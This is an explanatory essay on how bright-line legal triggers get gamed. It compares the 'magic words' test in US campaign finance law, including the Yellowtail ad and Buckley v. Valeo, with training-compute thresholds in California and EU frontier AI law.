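# How bright-line triggers get gamed: campaign finance law and frontier AI regulation

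## What is a bright-line trigger, and why do lawmakers use one?

A bright-line trigger is a fixed, checkable fact, such as a number or a word, that decides whether a legal duty applies. In most US states, for example, a driver commits an offence at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent, even if he feels sober. Legislatures use such triggers in US campaign finance law, which has regulated the money behind federal elections since the 1970s, and in the much newer law on frontier AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI models. With a bright line, people can work out in advance whether a law covers them, but those who want to avoid the law can also see exactly what to change.

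A few days before the 1996 federal election, an out-of-state nonprofit corporation broadcast an ad in Montana about Bill Yellowtail, a candidate for Congress. *Issue and Express Advocacy* (Potter and Jowers, 2003) reprints the ad in full. It accused Yellowtail of hitting his wife, being a convicted felon and failing to pay child support, and closed with "Call Bill Yellowtail. Tell him to support family values." The ad never asked anyone to vote against him. Federal law at the time covered only express advocacy, meaning communication that explicitly urges the election or defeat of an identified candidate, and courts looked for phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". Without those words, the ad counted as discussion of an issue, so the sponsor could keep its donors secret and pay for the ad with corporate money that the law barred from express advocacy. Critics call this a sham issue ad, meaning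 a campaign ad worded as policy debate.

California's 2025 AI law covers a general-purpose model only if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which is a little under two-thirds of the threshold. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-3, released the same month, is 4.6 × 10^26, well over the threshold. There is no sign that OpenAI sized GPT-4.5 to suit a legal threshold, and California had not yet passed its law, so the case is not comparable to the Yellowtail ad. But it does show that a developer can build one of the leading models of its day and still be exempt.

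### Rules and standards

Instead of a bright-line rule, a legislature can write a standard, a legal test that needs judgement when someone applies it. "No faster than 65 miles per hour" is a rule, while "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. The usual starting point for choosing between them is an economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), which distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or agency judges what somebody has done.

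Whether a law's details are settled before or after people act determines who has to work them out. To write a good speed limit, officials must first study roads and accidents, which is expensive. Writing "reasonable" costs almost nothing, but then every driver has to guess what it means, and courts have to decide again in each case. Kaplow concludes that rules usually cost more to create and standards usually cost more to interpret and apply, so the better choice depends heavily on how often the law will be applied.

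Suppose a rule costs $5 million more to write than a standard, and each application of the standard costs $50,000 more in legal advice and official time. The rule becomes cheaper after 100 applications. Applications include every time somebody takes advice before acting, and most of those never reach a court. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

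Federal campaigns produce many ads in every election cycle, so Kaplow's reasoning favors rules for campaign finance. The choice is less clear for frontier AI. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations. By extrapolating current trends, Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10^25. Judging by frequency alone, a law that covers a handful of models a year may work better as a standard, but the case for a rule gets stronger as the number of models rises.

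Predictability matters as well as frequency. A developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars or more on a training run has good reason to want to know its legal duties in advance, and it can work them out faster from a number than from a word like "reasonable". But the research behind a rule goes out of date, and in AI this happens quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advised policymakers to build in ways to change the figure and, where needed, to replace what it measures.

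### Money, speech and US elections

The Constitution gives US campaign finance law a further reason for bright lines. The main statute, the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, has been amended several times. It covers contributions, which are money or services given to a candidate or party, and expenditures, which are money spent directly, for instance on an ad. An expenditure is independent if the spender does not coordinate it with the candidate. If they coordinate, the law may treat the spending as an in-kind contribution. The statute also requires campaigns and many outside spenders to report where their money came from and where it went. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects the reports and handles civil enforcement.

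Reaching a large audience costs money, so a limit on political money also partly limits political speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions as a guard against corruption but struck down limits on expenditures. It also upheld disclosure requirements but narrowed them. Corporations and unions faced stricter rules and could not pay for express advocacy from their own treasuries until 2010, when the Court lifted that ban for independent spending.

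*Buckley* also dealt with vagueness. The Act used broad terms, covering spending "relative to" a candidate or "for the purpose of influencing" an election, and violations carried criminal penalties. As Potter and Jowers explain, the Court wanted to give speakers fair notice of what the law covered and to protect speech that had nothing to do with elections. If the law's reach depended on what a speaker meant or how an audience took the words, the Court expected people to give up lawful speech because they could not tell whether the government would punish it. The Court therefore read the statute to cover only express advocacy and listed sample phrases, which lawyers came to call the "magic words". It adopted this test while conceding that the distinction between discussing candidates and urging their election "may often dissolve in practical application".

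Kaplow's analysis has no separate category for speech deterred by a vague law. A vague speech law can silence a critic of the government in the weeks before an election, which is more serious than some people driving too slowly because a speed limit is vague. US courts will accept a rule that allows a good deal of evasion if it keeps such critics from being silenced.

### What training compute measures

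The AI thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating in FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

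For a language model, anyone who knows two facts can estimate the total. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. The usual approximation is:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations.

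The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on any given token. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion is about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3 percent short of 10^25, the line above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek aimed to stay below it. The formula leaves out some operations, such as those that compare tokens with one another, so the true figure could be on either side of the line.

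It matters, too, which stages of the work go into the sum. The 33 trillion tokens belong to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then put V4 through several more:

- **Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. DeepSeek used it to start off separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.
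- **Distillation** trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model and so passes on ability at a fraction of the original compute. DeepSeek used a form of it to merge its specialists into a single model.

If these stages added more than about 3 percent to the estimate for V4-Pro, the total would pass 10^25. California's law counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards its own threshold, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

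Training compute excludes inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer a question. Developers can now improve a model's performance by letting it reason longer before it replies. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, took roughly a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute by the same formula, yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports comparable results on reasoning tasks when Flash has a larger thinking budget. Flash still trails Pro on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

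### Proxies and the people they sort

Lawmakers use training compute as an easily measured proxy for what they care about, a model's capacity to do serious harm. Pistillo and colleagues make a good case for it. More compute has generally meant more capable models, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Training above a high threshold is also so expensive that the rule leaves out universities and small firms. They also say that compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms will weaken the link between compute and capability, so they would use a threshold only as a filter to identify models that need a closer look.

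The link between training compute and capability already does not always hold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

Outsiders can also find a compute threshold hard to check, because the developer knows its own total but they often have to infer it. When companies publish too little, Epoch AI estimates the total from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. By mid-2025 it had listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believed were below that level but might be above it.

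Any imperfect proxy will catch some harmless cases (overinclusion) and miss some harmful ones (underinclusion). In an invented population of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and a compute line catches 22 of the 100. The "before" rows in the table show how the line sorts the models before anyone has reacted to it.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, before anyone reacts | 16 | 6 |
| Missed, before anyone reacts | 4 | 74 |
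| Caught, after developers adjust | 10 | 4 |
| Missed, after developers adjust | 10 | 76 |

At first the line works well, catching 80 percent of the dangerous models with six false alarms. Once developers have read the law, eight of the 22 get under the line at modest cost without making their models any less capable. Six of those eight models are dangerous, so the law now catches half of the dangerous models. Hardly anyone moves in the other direction, because that would mean rearranging a project to take on legal duties. Lowering the line would bring back some of the missing models, but it would also cover more harmless ones and give developers just above the new line the same reason to get under it.

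Standards can produce these errors too. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A detailed rule can track its target closely, and a court can apply a standard crudely. A single number is easy to apply and predictable, but using one means accepting the errors in the table.

The developers in the example did nothing illegal. Lawyers call what they did avoidance, which means lawfully arranging one's conduct so that a rule does not apply. Evasion means unlawfully hiding or misreporting conduct to which the rule does apply, as when a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations and reports half that. Investigators and penalties can deal with evasion, but only a change in the rule, or in how courts read it, can stop avoidance. Both avoidance and evasion count as gaming when they defeat the rule's purpose. Some avoidance is harmless or even welcome, as when a firm stays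 under a compute line by building a weaker and safer model, which is roughly what the legislature hoped for.

Brookings reports that some observers of California's law worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations, or structure their businesses to avoid the $500 million revenue line that brings heavier duties. How many do so will depend on how much they lose by it. Yellowtail's opponents lost almost nothing by leaving out two words, but a developer that halves its training compute ordinarily gets a weaker model, unless it can make up the loss in a way the law does not count.

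## How did campaign advertisers escape the "magic words" line?

The line that Yellowtail's opponents stayed behind was the Supreme Court's work. Congress had written something much broader. In 1974 it capped at $1,000 a year what anyone could spend independently "relative to a clearly identified candidate", which took in nearly any paid message that mentioned one. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Court narrowed that phrase in stages, which Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly retraced in a 2003 opinion for the U.S. District Court in Washington:

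1. The Court found "relative to" too indefinite to show a speaker where lawful speech ended.
2. It looked at the rest of the sentence, where Congress had mentioned spending "advocating the election or defeat of" a candidate, and took "relative to" to mean the same thing.
3. It decided that this was still too loose. Candidates, and incumbents above all, campaign on public issues, so a speaker discussing an issue could not be sure that nobody would hear a plea for votes.
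4. It therefore confined the cap to messages that advocate a candidate's election or defeat "in express terms". In footnote 52 it gave examples. Those in favor of a candidate were "vote for", "elect", "support", "cast your ballot for" and "Smith for Congress", and those against one were "vote against", "defeat" and "reject".

The Court then struck the cap down anyway, partly because the narrowed version would be easy to evade. Anyone who left out the express words could still spend without limit to promote a candidate. But the Court upheld a disclosure rule for people who spent more than $100 a year to influence an election, after giving it the same narrow reading. Pepper (1997), in *Recasting the Issue Ad*, points out that the Court did not mention the weakness again when it upheld this rule.

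Footnote 52 listed its words only as examples. Congress wrote "expressly advocating" into the statute in 1976, and over the next decade lower courts came to treat the list as a test, looking for those words or close synonyms.

The Supreme Court first applied the test to a real publication in *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986). The group was an anti-abortion nonprofit corporation whose newsletter normally went to 2,000 or 3,000 people. Shortly before the September 1978 primaries, it printed more than 100,000 copies of a special edition. As Potter and Jowers describe it, the edition urged readers to "vote pro-life", identified the candidates who qualified and included a coupon to take to the polls. It also carried a disclaimer that it endorsed nobody. The Court still held that this was express advocacy. Telling people to vote for pro-life candidates and then naming them was "in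 effect" an explicit directive, only "marginally less direct" than "Vote for Smith". The justices seem to have relied only on the text, not on the print run or the approaching primary.

The group still won, because the Court held that the government could not apply the ban on corporate election spending to a corporation formed to spread political ideas and not to amass capital. For other corporations and for unions, the more important part of the ruling concerned the statute's ban on spending treasury money "in connection with" a federal election. The Court now read that ban, too, as covering only express advocacy.

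### What the missing words were worth

A corporation or union that wanted to say "vote for" in an ad had to pay for it through a political action committee (PAC), a separate fund of voluntary donations. The table compares such an ad with one that left the words out, assuming the sponsor acted independently of the candidate.

| | With express advocacy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate or union treasury money | Banned | Allowed |
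| Gifts from an individual donor | At most $5,000 a year to a PAC | No limit |
| Reporting of spending and donors | Required | Not required |

Wealthy individuals gained less. After *Buckley* they could already spend unlimited amounts of their own money on express advocacy, so the benefit of avoiding the magic words was secrecy. *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on a 2002 Act that drew a sharper line, gives the example of "Republicans for Clean Air", a group consisting of two brothers.

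In 2000 the National Rifle Association ran two nearly identical radio ads. One ended with "Vote George W. Bush for President", and the association's PAC paid for it. The other left out that sentence, and the association paid for it from its corporate treasury. Judge Kollar-Kotelly called the second ad a "poster child" for how little the magic words test could distinguish.

### The Yellowtail ad, clause by clause

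The 1996 Montana ad opened with "Who is Bill Yellowtail?" That question met half of the legal test because it clearly identified a candidate. The ad would meet the other half only if the rest of the script expressly urged his defeat.

The ad began with the charges about his wife and his felony conviction, which concern his character and have nothing to do with a bill. (In the U.S. Supreme Court's version of the script, his excuse is that her nose "was not broken", while Potter and Jowers print the line without the "not".) The script then turned from his unpaid child support to a past vote against child support enforcement. That vote was the only public business in the ad, and the sponsor named no pending measure that viewers could act on.

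The ad closed by asking viewers to call Yellowtail and tell him to "support family values". He was a candidate, not a member of Congress, so callers could not have changed a vote there. "Support" is on the footnote 52 list, but the word did not count because the ad told viewers to ask Yellowtail to support something, not to support Yellowtail. If the sponsor had ended the ad with "Vote against Bill Yellowtail" instead, it would have been express advocacy.

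The sponsor called itself Citizens for Reform. Potter and Jowers thought it looked like a shell for moving money into the race anonymously. Neither they nor the Supreme Court names a donor. The justices said the idea that the ad was purely about family values "strains credulity".

### Why it took until 1996

Advertisers could have done this from 1976. They took nearly twenty years to make a practice of it, according to Krasno and Sorauf (2003) in *Evaluating the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act (BCRA)*, an expert report the two political scientists wrote for the defenders of the 2002 Act. Douglas Bailey, a political consultant, testified that after Watergate, candidates wanted voters to see them cleaning up politics.

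Large-scale issue advertising began in 1993, when the health insurance industry spent $6.5 million on ads in which a couple called Harry and Louise worried about President Clinton's health plan. The ads concerned a single policy, and no election was near. Pepper, a critic of later issue ads, thinks that campaigns like this one can enrich public debate.

In 1995 the Democratic National Committee used the format to promote Clinton himself. That year the FEC advised that parties could pay for "legislative advocacy" ads partly with soft money (donations outside the federal limits), even if the ads named a candidate, as long as they avoided express advocacy. State parties could use a larger share of soft money than national parties could. The national parties took advantage of this rule too by transferring soft money to state parties, $280 million of it in 2000.

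The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, followed in 1996 with ads in House races. It openly said then that it wanted to help Democrats, but in the later lawsuit it maintained that election results had "never been the point". The evidence against this claim included an October 1996 memo from its own files about buying airtime for a Senate candidate in Illinois, in places where the candidate could not afford ads. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, responded through a corporation called The Coalition: Americans Working for Real Change, which took advice from pollsters on how to influence the same elections.

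Twelve of the 32 first-term House Republicans the unions targeted lost their seats, though that doesn't prove the ads defeated them. Krasno and Sorauf think it is unclear whether such spending changed many votes, because both sides spent heavily on the same few races.

Sponsors also chose which name to put on an ad. A union official explained that in some places an ad from the "Coalition to Make Our Voices Heard" did better than one from "the men and women of the AFL-CIO". Raymond Strother, a consultant, described filming a candidate with two cameras. The campaign kept the film from one and sold the nearly identical film from the other to an outside group for a nominal fee.

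The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs investigated the 1996 elections and reported in 1998. The Republican majority focused on Democratic fundraising and the Democratic minority on Republican practices, including the Yellowtail ad, but both agreed that soft money had caused a "meltdown" of the campaign finance system. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican on the committee, wrote that soft money and "bogus issue advertising" had left "little more than a pile of legal rubble".

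Spending on issue ads kept rising, though the growth is better established than the totals. The Annenberg Public Policy Center estimated that sponsors spent $135 million to $150 million in the 1996 election cycle, roughly $250 million to $340 million in the 1998 cycle, and over $500 million in the 2000 cycle. Krasno and Sorauf give much lower figures for airtime alone in the 75 largest television markets, with $31 million in 1998 and $260 million in 2000. The Annenberg estimates cover two years at a time and more kinds of cost, which accounts for some of the gap but is unlikely to explain a nearly tenfold difference for 1998.

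### How many campaign ads used the words?

Candidates' own commercials offer the clearest check on the "magic words" test because they are campaign ads by definition. Federal law covered them whatever their wording, so candidates had no legal reason to avoid "vote for". Krasno and Sorauf found that only 4 percent of about 236,000 airings in 1998 and 5 percent of about 430,000 in 2000 used verbs such as "vote for", "elect" or "defeat". Adding slogans like "Smith for Congress" raised the 2000 figure to 10 percent. Another expert, Kenneth Goldstein, put it at 11.4 percent.

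If an outside group had sponsored these commercials, the magic words test would have missed about nine in ten of them. Advertisers did not regret leaving the words out. Strother said that telling viewers what to do worked less well than making a case and letting them decide. Bailey called "vote for" and "vote against" "clumsy words". Krasno and Sorauf compare campaign ads to car commercials, which seldom tell anyone to buy a Chevrolet.

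An outside group could therefore avoid the law without making its ad any less effective. As a result, of the interest-group ads that referred to a federal candidate in the 2000 cycle, 74,024 were run without a PAC and only 3,663 were paid for by PACs, according to Kollar-Kotelly's figures. The Brennan Center's *Campaign Advertising and Issue Advocacy* (2008), a later guide to drafting state laws, calls writing campaign ads without the magic words "child's play".

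A special panel of three federal judges heard the challenge to the 2002 Act. They disagreed about most of it, but even Judge Karen Henderson, who would have struck down nearly all of the Act, agreed with the others that very few ads of any kind used express words. The Supreme Court drew on all three judges' findings when it called the magic words requirement "functionally meaningless".

### The fight over "Buying Time"

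It is harder to say how many of the outside groups' ads were really campaign ads. The best-known attempt to count them was "Buying Time", a pair of studies on the 1998 and 2000 elections. They came from the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University that wanted Congress to pass the new law.

The center bought storyboards, which are scripts with still pictures, from a firm that tracked political commercials in the 75 largest markets. Goldstein had students without special training judge whether each ad was meant to inform people or urge action on a bill or issue, or instead to build support or opposition for a candidate. The students put nearly all the candidates' and parties' ads in the second category, but only about half of those from interest groups.

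The timing of the ads fits the students' judgments fairly well. In 1998, 85 percent of the issue ads that students thought were aimed at a candidate ran after August, while 59 percent of the ones they considered "genuine" ran before September.

The center used these answers to predict how many genuine issue ads the new line would catch. The line would cover broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. For 1998 the center published a figure of 7 percent, and senators relied on its work in debate. Opponents later obtained its emails and data through the courts, and several rival percentages emerged:

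| Measure for 1998 | Result |
|---|---|
| Genuine ads caught, out of all genuine ads by groups that year | 6 percent |
| Genuine ads caught, out of all group ads caught | 14.7 percent |
| Genuine ads caught, out of all group ads caught, as recalculated by the opponents' expert | 44.4 to 64 percent |

The first two rows use the same ads but different denominators, which can change the result considerably. In the previous section's example of 100 AI models, the line caught six of the 80 harmless models, or 7.5 percent, but those six made up 27 percent of everything it caught. An advocacy group worried about its next ad would want the first kind of figure. A court deciding whether a speech law reaches too far would find the second more useful, because it has to compare the protected speech the law catches with the speech it may properly regulate.

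Opponents also objected that researchers had changed the students' answers. Roll Call's *Issue-Ad Report at Heart of Reform Debate* (2003) reports that in March 2001, as a Senate debate approached, Brennan Center staff phoned Goldstein at a Florida airport and read him the text of some ads, and he overruled his students and moved the ads from genuine to sham. The Washington Examiner's *An Appearance of Corruption*, a polemic by David Tell, opinion editor of the Weekly Standard, makes the charge most fully. Tell reports that the opponents' expert, James Gibson, checked 25 of the 1998 storyboards and found that someone had altered eight of the codings. He also quotes the center's president privately telling a colleague that the published findings were "flat-out false".

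Thomas Mann, a political scientist who had also testified for the Act's defenders, replied in Brookings' *No Merit in Brennan Center Smear Campaign* that the changes were ordinary data cleaning. He wrote that 26 of 31 ads Goldstein recoded for 2000 moved towards "genuine", which hurt the reformers' case. This is a good answer to the charge that Goldstein skewed the whole data set, but a weaker defence of the disputed percentages. By Krasno and Sorauf's count, all the genuine airings that the new line would have caught came from only three commercials in 1998 and six in 2000, so recoding one or two could change the percentages substantially.

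Goldstein told Roll Call that without his changes the 2000 figure would have risen only from 0.6 to 2.3 percent. Tell reports that he conceded a figure of 17 percent in his deposition. The two percentages may be shares of different totals.

The judges disagreed about the studies. Henderson gave them no significant weight. Kollar-Kotelly was "troubled" by the recoding and would not accept the percentages, though she upheld the new line on other evidence. Judge Richard Leon found the studies credible despite their flaws, settled on 14.7 percent for 1998 and 17 percent for 2000, and concluded that this was too much protected speech for the law to cover. The Supreme Court noted the dispute and declined to pick a number, but it was satisfied that the "vast majority" of the ads had an electoral purpose.

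The figures on candidates' own commercials do not depend on any of this, because nobody had to guess the purpose of those ads. The magic words test would look just as poor without "Buying Time".

### The case for the advertisers

Anyone who calls an ad a sham has already decided what it was for. Many of these ads criticized what officeholders had done, and such criticism is among the most strongly protected kinds of speech. An ad can also have two purposes. A union that wants a congressman to change his vote has good reason to run an ad in October, when he is most afraid of losing, and the ad may both change his vote and hurt his chances of reelection. The students who coded ads for "Buying Time" had to choose between issue and candidate, so their answers could not show how many ads were both.

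The Court said in *Buckley* that urging a candidate's election or defeat deserves no less protection than discussing policy. On that view, even after showing that an issue ad is really a campaign ad, the government must still justify controlling who may pay for it. Judge Leon found no sufficient basis for keeping corporate and union money out of genuine issue ads just because an election was near.

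In 2002 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tried to show the danger by running an ad that the new line would cover. The ad, about gay rights, ran in the district of Dennis Hastert, then Speaker of the House, just before his primary. Krasno and Sorauf reply that the group had to manufacture its example because real ones were so rare. They add that it could have asked viewers to call "their representatives" without naming Hastert, run the ad at another time, or paid with regulated money. These suggestions are sensible, but the first two would have had the ACLU reword or reschedule a lawful message to avoid the rule, much as Citizens for Reform had done.

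Some of the ads are much harder to defend as lobbying. A builders' association ran one about penalties for child molesters, and admitted that the subject was of no particular concern to contractors. A trucking group, calling itself the Foundation for Responsible Government, praised a Senate challenger on health care and taxes. It opposed the sitting senator because he had backed a ban on triple-trailer trucks. The Chamber of Commerce attacked candidates over prescription drugs when Congress had no bill on the subject before it, and some of those candidates were not in Congress. These cases show that some sponsors used issues as cover for campaigning, but not how many did. To separate the truckers' ad from the ACLU's, an official would have had to judge the sponsor's motives or the ad's likely effect, and the *Buckley* Court had adopted its list of words to avoid such judgments.

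## What went wrong when campaign rules were vague?

Before the Supreme Court decided *Buckley* in 1976, government lawyers had used the Federal Election Campaign Act against people who were arguing about policy. On May 31, 1972, the National Committee for Impeachment paid $17,850 for a two-page New York Times advertisement calling for President Nixon's impeachment over the Vietnam War. About half the ad reprinted a House resolution. The rest listed an "Honor Roll" of members who backed the resolution, asked readers for a dollar or more, and promised help to House candidates.

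Under the 1971 Act, any group that raised or spent more than $1,000 in a year "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election was a political committee and had to register, file reports and name its larger donors. A trial judge agreed with the government that the ad made the impeachment group a political committee, and ordered the group to stop taking in or spending money until it registered.

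The promise to help House candidates gave the government a reasonable argument. But its lawyers also argued that the ad criticized Nixon's position on the war, that the war was a campaign issue and that Nixon was running for reelection. Judge Oakes (1972), in *United States of America v. the National Committee for Impeachment*, replied that this reasoning would turn every local chapter of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, into a political committee, because the environment is an issue in campaign after campaign. It would do the same to a Boy Scout troop that advertised for members as a way to fight juvenile delinquency.

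Oakes reversed the order. He read the Act to cover only spending that a candidate had authorized or controlled, and only groups whose "major purpose" was to nominate or elect candidates. He admitted that officials would now have to determine each group's major purpose, which also takes judgement. The Supreme Court later adopted a version of the major-purpose test in *Buckley*, and the FEC applies it case by case.

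That September the ACLU and its New York branch offered the Times another ad, this one opposing a bill to limit court-ordered busing, which sent children to schools outside their neighborhoods to end segregation. The ad also praised 102 congressmen who had taken the same side. The Times refused to run it. At the time, the Act limited what candidates could spend on media, and a newspaper that charged for an ad "on behalf of" a candidate committed a crime unless the candidate certified in writing that the cost was within his limit. Congress had not defined "on behalf of", and the newspaper's lawyers did not want to risk prosecution over its meaning.

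Nobody in government had threatened the ACLU. A three-judge court blocked enforcement, and the Times printed the ad on October 27. Officials then swore that the ad had never needed certificates from the 102 congressmen, but maintained that it disparaged Nixon's position on busing and so fell under a separate rule for attacks on candidates. Judge Parker pointed out in *Am. Civil Liberties Union, Inc. v. Jennings* (1973) that newspapers unsure whether an ad needed a certificate would predictably demand one, and a candidate could then block the ad by refusing to sign. His court struck down the certificate system, but the Supreme Court later vacated the judgment as moot.

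In *Buckley* the U.S. Supreme Court explained this problem by quoting *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), a case about a Texas law that made union organizers register before they asked workers to join. An organizer may intend only to talk about unions, but some listeners will hear an invitation to join. If his liability depends on what they hear, he has to "hedge and trim", leaving out things the law allows him to say. The Court adopted the express advocacy test to prevent this loss of lawful speech, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

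### Reading ads in context

Because that remedy was so easy to avoid, the FEC and some judges looked for a test that considered context. On October 28, 1980, a week before the presidential election, Harvey Furgatch ran a full-page ad in the New York Times headed "Don't let him do it". In it, he accused President Carter of "low-level campaigning" and of trying to buy entire cities with public funds, and warned that the country might face four more years of him. The ad used none of the footnote 52 phrases. Furgatch ran it again in the Boston Globe, without the notice that no candidate had authorized it, and spent about $25,000 in all. In 1983 the FEC sued him for omitting the notice and not reporting the spending.

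The trial judge dismissed the case. He thought "it" could mean Carter's conduct in the campaign, so the ad might be urging people to stop that conduct rather than vote against him. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him. Judge Farris (1987), in *Federal Election Commission v. Harvey Furgatch*, agreed that the case was "a very close call", but he rejected a list of magic words because campaigners could evade it by choosing words just outside the list. To count as express advocacy, an ad had to be "susceptible of no other reasonable interpretation" than as a call to vote for or against a particular candidate, when read as a whole and with limited reference to outside events. It also had to contain a clear plea for action, and that action had to be voting. Furgatch's ad met this test because, a week before the election, voting was the only way readers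 could stop Carter.

Farris meant the test to be narrow, and wrote that any reasonable alternative reading would take an ad outside the law. A federal judge had already accepted such a reading of Furgatch's ad, but the appeals court found it unreasonable. A speaker planning an ad would have had trouble predicting that ruling.

Advertisers could also easily get around the test by telling viewers to do something other than vote, as the Yellowtail ad did when it told them to phone the candidate. Three Republican members of the FEC (Hunter, McGahn and Petersen) note in *Statement on Advisory Opinion 2012-11 (Free Speech)* that the agency's own lawyers accepted in a later case that the Yellowtail ad was not express advocacy.

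### The "reasonable person" rule

In October 1995 the FEC added a version of the *Furgatch* test to its regulations at 11 CFR 100.22. Part (a) covers the magic words. Under part (b), an ad is also express advocacy if a reasonable person could interpret it only as advocating a candidate's election or defeat. The ad's "electoral portion" must be "unmistakable, unambiguous, and suggestive of only one meaning".

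Five months later a federal judge in Maine held that part (b) exceeded the FEC's powers, because the Supreme Court had read the Act more narrowly. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, affirmed the ruling in a short opinion. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1997, according to the FEC.

The Fourth Circuit was harsher. Shortly before the 1992 election, the Christian Action Network, a conservative nonprofit, ran a television ad about Bill Clinton's support for gay rights. The ad turned a smiling picture of Clinton into a dark photographic negative, then showed film of a gay rights march. The narrator asked, "Is this your vision for a better America?" and told viewers whom to contact about "traditional family values", but never mentioned voting. The FEC sued, arguing that the words, images, music and editing together amounted to an unmistakable call to vote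 against Clinton.

A judge asked the FEC's lawyer in court why voters who agreed with Clinton on gay rights would see the Christian Action Network's ad as negative. The lawyer answered that a reasonable person would know what a group with "Christian Action" in its name thought of Clinton's position. Judge Luttig (1997), in *Federal Election Commission v. Christian Action Network*, objected that the right to run an ad would then depend on who the speaker was. He described the agency's position as little more than a claim that it would know express advocacy "when it sees it". The network had already won the case, and the court now ordered the FEC to pay the network's legal costs because the agency's position had not been "substantially justified".

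Luttig also wrote that, apart from its last sentence, the script could have come from Clinton's own campaign. He was right about the words, but the claim is hard to believe of the ad as filmed. Still, the case shows how a political opponent can use a vague rule. The chairman of the Democratic National Committee had asked stations to stop showing the ad, and the committee later filed a brief supporting the FEC.

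The FEC then voted 6–0 not to enforce part (b) in the First and Fourth Circuits, and in 2001 the Fourth Circuit held it unconstitutional. For several years, the same ad about a presidential candidate could therefore count as express advocacy in California but not in Virginia.

The FEC revived part (b) after 2003, when the Supreme Court explained that *Buckley* had been interpreting a particular statute and had not made express advocacy a constitutional limit. Hunter and colleagues complain that the FEC did this nationwide in a confidential enforcement case, without asking for public comment. In July 2008 a new Virginia group, The Real Truth About Obama (later The Real Truth About Abortion), challenged the rule. It planned two radio ads about Barack Obama's abortion record and argued that the rule's vagueness was deterring it from running them.

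This time the Fourth Circuit upheld part (b). In *The Real Truth About Abortion, Inc. v. Federal Election Commission*, Judge Niemeyer (2012) wrote that the court's 2001 decision could no longer stand, partly because the Supreme Court had since approved very similar wording in *Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007). The law had also become less strict. In the 1990s, corporations were banned from paying for ads that counted as express advocacy. Since 2010 they have only had to disclose information, and courts accept more uncertainty in a disclosure rule than in a ban.

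The group pointed out that the FEC and the trial judge had disagreed about whether one of its ads, "Change", was express advocacy. Niemeyer answered that close cases are "inherent in any kind of standards-based test". He added that the disagreement put "Change" outside the rule, since part (b) applies only when reasonable people could not differ. But the group got this reassurance more than three years after the election it had wanted to advertise in. Furgatch should have won under Niemeyer's reasoning, because a federal judge had agreed with him.

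### Asking the FEC first

A speaker who is unsure about an ad can ask the FEC for an advisory opinion. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which allowed corporations and unions to pay for independent election ads, the Supreme Court treated the need to ask as part of the burden. It cited these figures, drawing on a brief by former FEC chairmen:

- separate rules for 71 kinds of entity and 33 types of political speech
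- 568 pages of regulations
- 1,278 pages explaining and justifying the regulations
- 1,771 advisory opinions since 1975

These numbers measure complexity more than vagueness. A rulebook may be long because it answers many questions, and advisory opinions exist to make the law clearer. A better example is an FEC rule on corporate ads that was both complex and vague, which the Court called a "two-part, 11-factor balancing test". As Niemeyer recounts, the Court thought this rule left speakers with a choice between keeping quiet and asking the FEC to approve what they wanted to say. The Court compared the FEC's power to the licensing laws of 16th- and 17th-century England.

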